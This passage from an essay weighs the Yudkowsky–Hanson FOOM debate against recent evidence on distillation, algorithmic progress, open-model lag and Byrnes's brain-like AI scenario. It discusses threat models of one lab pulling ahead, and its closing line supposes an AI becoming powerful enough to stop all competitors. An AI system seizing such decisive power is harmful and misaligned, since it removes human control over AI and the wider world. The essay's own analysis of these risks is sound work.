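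Yudkowsky's view held up better for learned knowledge, at least the knowledge stored in a model's weights. Developers can sometimes combine two models by averaging their weights, but this generally works only if the models share their starting weights and early training. Subliminal learning is also strongest between such models.

Developers avoid this problem by training one model on another's outputs, which is called distillation. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained an open model with 32 billion weights on answers from its much larger R1 model. The smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems in a school mathematics competition, while the same base model solved 47.0% when trained with reinforcement learning instead. The smaller model's weights did not need to be compatible with R1's, because text served as the shared standard that Hanson had expected.

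It is hard to say how much the makers of open models owe to distillation. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an article from April 2026 that names distillation and talent as two ways they might keep up. In any case, matching a leading model takes much less compute than being first. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, though it marks the figure as speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored within two points of GPT-5 on the index, using about an eleventh of the compute.

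MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. Its estimates range from 16-fold to 60-fold per year depending on the method, and its forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. At 20-fold per year, a company that reached the leader's capability six months later would need less than a quarter of the compute the leader used.

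### A few big ideas or thousands of small ones?

Hanson listed conditions that would let the best competitor win by a wide margin, and Yudkowsky agreed with the list. The margin grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and shrinks if information leaks or competitors share standards. In AI, quality has turned out to depend on a few crucial choices, but information has also leaked.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. Replacing LSTMs with transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data for a further factor of 3.7. Smaller improvements also overlapped. Combining all the changes they had tested in small models, including the switch to transformers, raised efficiency by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate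 gains would have given 21.7.

This supports Yudkowsky's view that a few ideas matter enormously, but the total leaves out improvements in data, because the researchers considered the existing estimates too uncertain. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. The argument rests on experience, with little detailed evidence, but Patel and Han also found larger gains from data than from model design in their experiments. Developers improve data through many small decisions about what to collect, filter and repeat, which is much closer to Hanson's view.

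The big ideas also spread beyond the people who had them. Google researchers published the transformer, and OpenAI used it to build the first GPT a year later. But the gains from such ideas grow with scale, so a company can get a lasting lead by having more computing power, even when everyone knows its methods.

### How far behind are the others?

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. How closely these models follow the best closed ones is a fairly good test of whether one project can pull far ahead, because a company can't take back a capability that people already have on their own machines. Epoch AI found that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Mantell and Stewart, the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The gap is larger in cyber capabilities,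 according to research by the UK's AI institute reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

| Comparison | Average gap | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general index, October 2025 | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, general index, May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, cyber, August 2026 | 4–7 months | UK institute, in Semafor |
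| Open and closed models, cyber, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and US models, general index, since 2023 | 7 months | Epoch AI |

Chinese models have trailed US models by 4 to 14 months, and every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. So the United States has kept its lead for years without pulling away.

The leading companies are also close to one another. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score on Epoch's index, at 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Yet if AI research gave one company a private advantage, Anthropic would be the most likely to have it, because METR found that its progress had roughly doubled. OpenAI may have been speeding up in much the same way. If so, self-improvement is helping a few companies at once, which neither man described.

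All these figures are limited because outsiders mostly measure models they can use, while the leading laboratories have stronger ones they haven't released. OpenAI's loss data include an unreleased model, and Epoch lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased, with no index score. If a company uses its best model privately for three months, and open models trail its best public model by four months, the real gap is seven months. Competitors also can't distil the private model, because they never see its outputs.

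This is partly what UberTool planned to do. But UberTool would have sold only minor inventions, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sell their coding agents to anyone, including people who build competing models.

### Keeping score

In 2023 a blogger known as 1a3orn went through the book and judged each prediction by asking whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened. This was the essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*:

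| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or a working copy of a human brain on a computer? | AI | Slightly favoured the copy | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Can AIs easily share learned content? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI help others? | Hardly | Yes | Hanson |
| Does AI need a lot of compute? | No | More than Yudkowsky thought | Hanson |
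| Does AI need what people already know? | Not much | Yes | Unclear, leaning to Hanson |
| Will a few insights be enough? | Yes | No | Depends on the interpretation |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better overall, though the result could range from a draw to a clear win for Hanson depending on how one weighs the topics. The verdict on learned content is the most doubtful. Several commenters would have given that topic to Yudkowsky, because developers usually train new models from scratch instead of reusing old ones. Distillation has since strengthened Hanson's case, but only for knowledge that a model can express in its outputs.

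In 2021, Yudkowsky said that reality had turned out "to the further Eliezer side of Eliezer", because simple designs had begun to generalise with less complexity than even he had argued for. By his account, Hanson would have expected separate training for each subject and would not have predicted a system like GPT-3. Yudkowsky also conceded that he could now imagine people scaling an AI up to human level or somewhat beyond without any recursive self-improvement, and that he now found it more plausible that AI would stay at such levels for a while before an explosion.

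1a3orn searched the book for the argument about simple designs that Yudkowsky remembered making and couldn't find it. The closest match is the claim that an AI as good as people at biology research would need a mind that could learn many other jobs, which is about breadth rather than simplicity. Hanson gave Yudkowsky some support by calling it "pure fantasy" that anyone could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Pretraining works roughly that way, though the data contain an enormous amount of human knowledge.

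But Yudkowsky had been just as dismissive. In another post he listed ways people convince themselves they can build AI without understanding intelligence. His first example was to raise enough money for a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and run the most advanced neural networks on it, which is roughly what the leading companies did.

Neither man said precisely enough what would prove him wrong. "A few insights" could mean a simple program, a short list of discoveries, or a secret that one team finds by thinking hard, and the evidence is different for each. Even 1a3orn thought neither had been clear about what to expect. One reviewer of the tally compared such predictions to astrology, because after the events people were still arguing about what the predictions meant. The tally helps show which assumptions failed, but it is much less useful for deciding whom to trust about the next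 ten years.

Hanson still saw little urgency in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), where he said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, partly because people would know more later. That advice makes sense if progress is broad and gradual enough to give people time to respond.

### A different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the brain for clues about future AI, revived the case for a local takeoff in the 2025 essay *Foom & Doom*. Byrnes largely sets language models aside:

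1. The human brain uses a fairly simple learning method that language models lack. Its outer layer, the cortex, has a similar structure throughout, and the plan for the whole brain has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes. The same design that coped with life on the savannah later produced science and rockets.
2. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text. This makes them useful early on, but they will never reach superintelligence, however much companies add to them.
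3. An AI that learned as the brain does would need about a thousandth of the training compute that the largest language models used in 2022.
4. Most of the research would come before the new AI did anything impressive. After that, superintelligence might need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work.

A training run with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute would take 2 × 10²² operations, about a fifteenth of what GPT-3 took. At 2025 prices of roughly $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ operations, it would cost about $13,000, which tens of thousands of groups could afford. Byrnes therefore expects a small team to get from a method that hardly anyone cares about to superintelligence in two years at most, probably before the team has a product to sell. He guessed that the new method would arrive in 5 to 25 years.

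Unlike Yudkowsky, Byrnes thinks this wouldn't need recursive self-improvement. By the time such an AI was excellent at AI research, it would already be excellent at most other things, so improving itself would only shorten the last part of a short process.

Byrnes's claim about language models has become harder to defend. He expected them to remain research aids, like search engines and programming tools, but Anthropic's agents have since carried out a research project using their own methods. Reinforcement learning also lets a model find solutions that no human wrote down, so learning by imitating people doesn't put a firm limit on what it can do. Still, Epoch's trials found serious weaknesses in judgement, and a better learning method could exist even if language models go much further than Byrnes expected.

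The compute estimate is based mostly on Byrnes's views about what the brain calculates. He thinks a single gaming card might be enough to run a human-level AI. One commenter objected that storing the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses at one byte each would take 100,000 gigabytes, the memory of about 3,000 32-gigabyte cards. But nobody knows how much of that detail an AI would need to copy.

The fourth claim matters most for locality, and Ryan Greenblatt criticised it in detail. He argued that a weak, wasteful version of the new method would probably come first, and that companies could run it in the huge data centres they had built for language models. He expected such a system to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also said that a simple idea can take years to develop. An explanation of a language model's core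 fits in 30 pages, but researchers took many years to get from that core to today's systems.

Another critic argued that partial versions of the brain's design should be useful, because evolution found the design through small changes that each had to be useful. Byrnes replied that they might be, but that they would only do things language models could already do, so hardly anyone would notice them.

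The transformer is the best recent precedent for a new method with a better scaling curve. In small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, it was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower level. This supports Byrnes's point that old scaling laws may be a poor guide to a new method. But the transformer helped most at large scale, whereas Byrnes expects a breakthrough that almost anyone could use.

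*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a later post by Byrnes, starts from three estimates that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. He thinks people misread these figures as evidence of a long series of small inventions, when much of the pattern comes from language models' dependence on data and compute. A method that needed little of either might not improve in the same way. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* is more cautious. It finds plausible arguments both for and against a software intelligence explosion when algorithmic gains grow with scale.

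### A research community inside one company

Hanson thought progress needed thousands of small insights, and that these would come from a large community whose members share them. A company with the equivalent of a million automated researchers could have such a community in its own data centres, and could collect thousands of small insights without publishing any. Methods also spread now when researchers leave to join a competitor, which copies of a model don't do.

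Faster research also makes the same delay matter more. Suppose the followers repeat everything the leader does exactly four months later. The leader's advantage in software efficiency is then whatever it gains in four months:

| Efficiency doubles every | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 4.6 months (the sixfold annual rate) | 1.8 times |
| month | 16 times |
| week | more than 100,000 times |

So the four-month gap is good evidence against a runaway leader now, but it doesn't rule one out during a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky's conclusion could still be right even though methods spread much more easily than he expected.

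Automated research could also help the followers. Reproducing a known result is easier than finding it, because researchers know it is possible and what score to aim for. Current agents do best at this kind of work. If followers can use agents to cut their delay from four months to one, a leader whose efficiency doubles every month would be only twice as efficient as they are, instead of 16 times.

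The leader would also depend on other companies for chips, electricity and money, unlike the basement team Yudkowsky had in mind. Its need for chips would limit how fast it could pull ahead, and its chip suppliers would have some influence over it.

Byrnes's scenario would remove much of that dependence. Automated researchers might find a brain-like method sooner than people would, probably inside a large company that could immediately run it on hundreds of thousands of chips. Byrnes is more concerned with what happens after the discovery. A method that works on ten chips would be easy to steal and hard to regulate, so the company would keep its lead only if it kept the method secret, or if its AI became powerful enough to stop everyone else before the secret got out.
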